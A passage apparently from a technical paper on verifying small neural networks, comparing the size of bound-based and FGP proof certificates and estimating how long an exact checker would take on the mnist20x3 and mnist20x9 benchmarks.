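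Bound-based certificates can be far smaller. For the 20-neuron version of Example B with C = 14, the certificate can consist of just the slopes of the two lines for each neuron.

Checking an FGP certificate would also save little work, because the checker has to compute the same gradients for the same patterns as the original search. The main benefit would be using a simple, exact program instead of optimised graphics-card code. If that program were 2,100 times slower than FGP, as the Imandra checker was than Marabou's own checker, the median check would take about 25 seconds on mnist20x3 and more than four hours on mnist20x9. The published tool can return the number of regions it visits, so the length of the certificates could be measured by rerunning the original tests.
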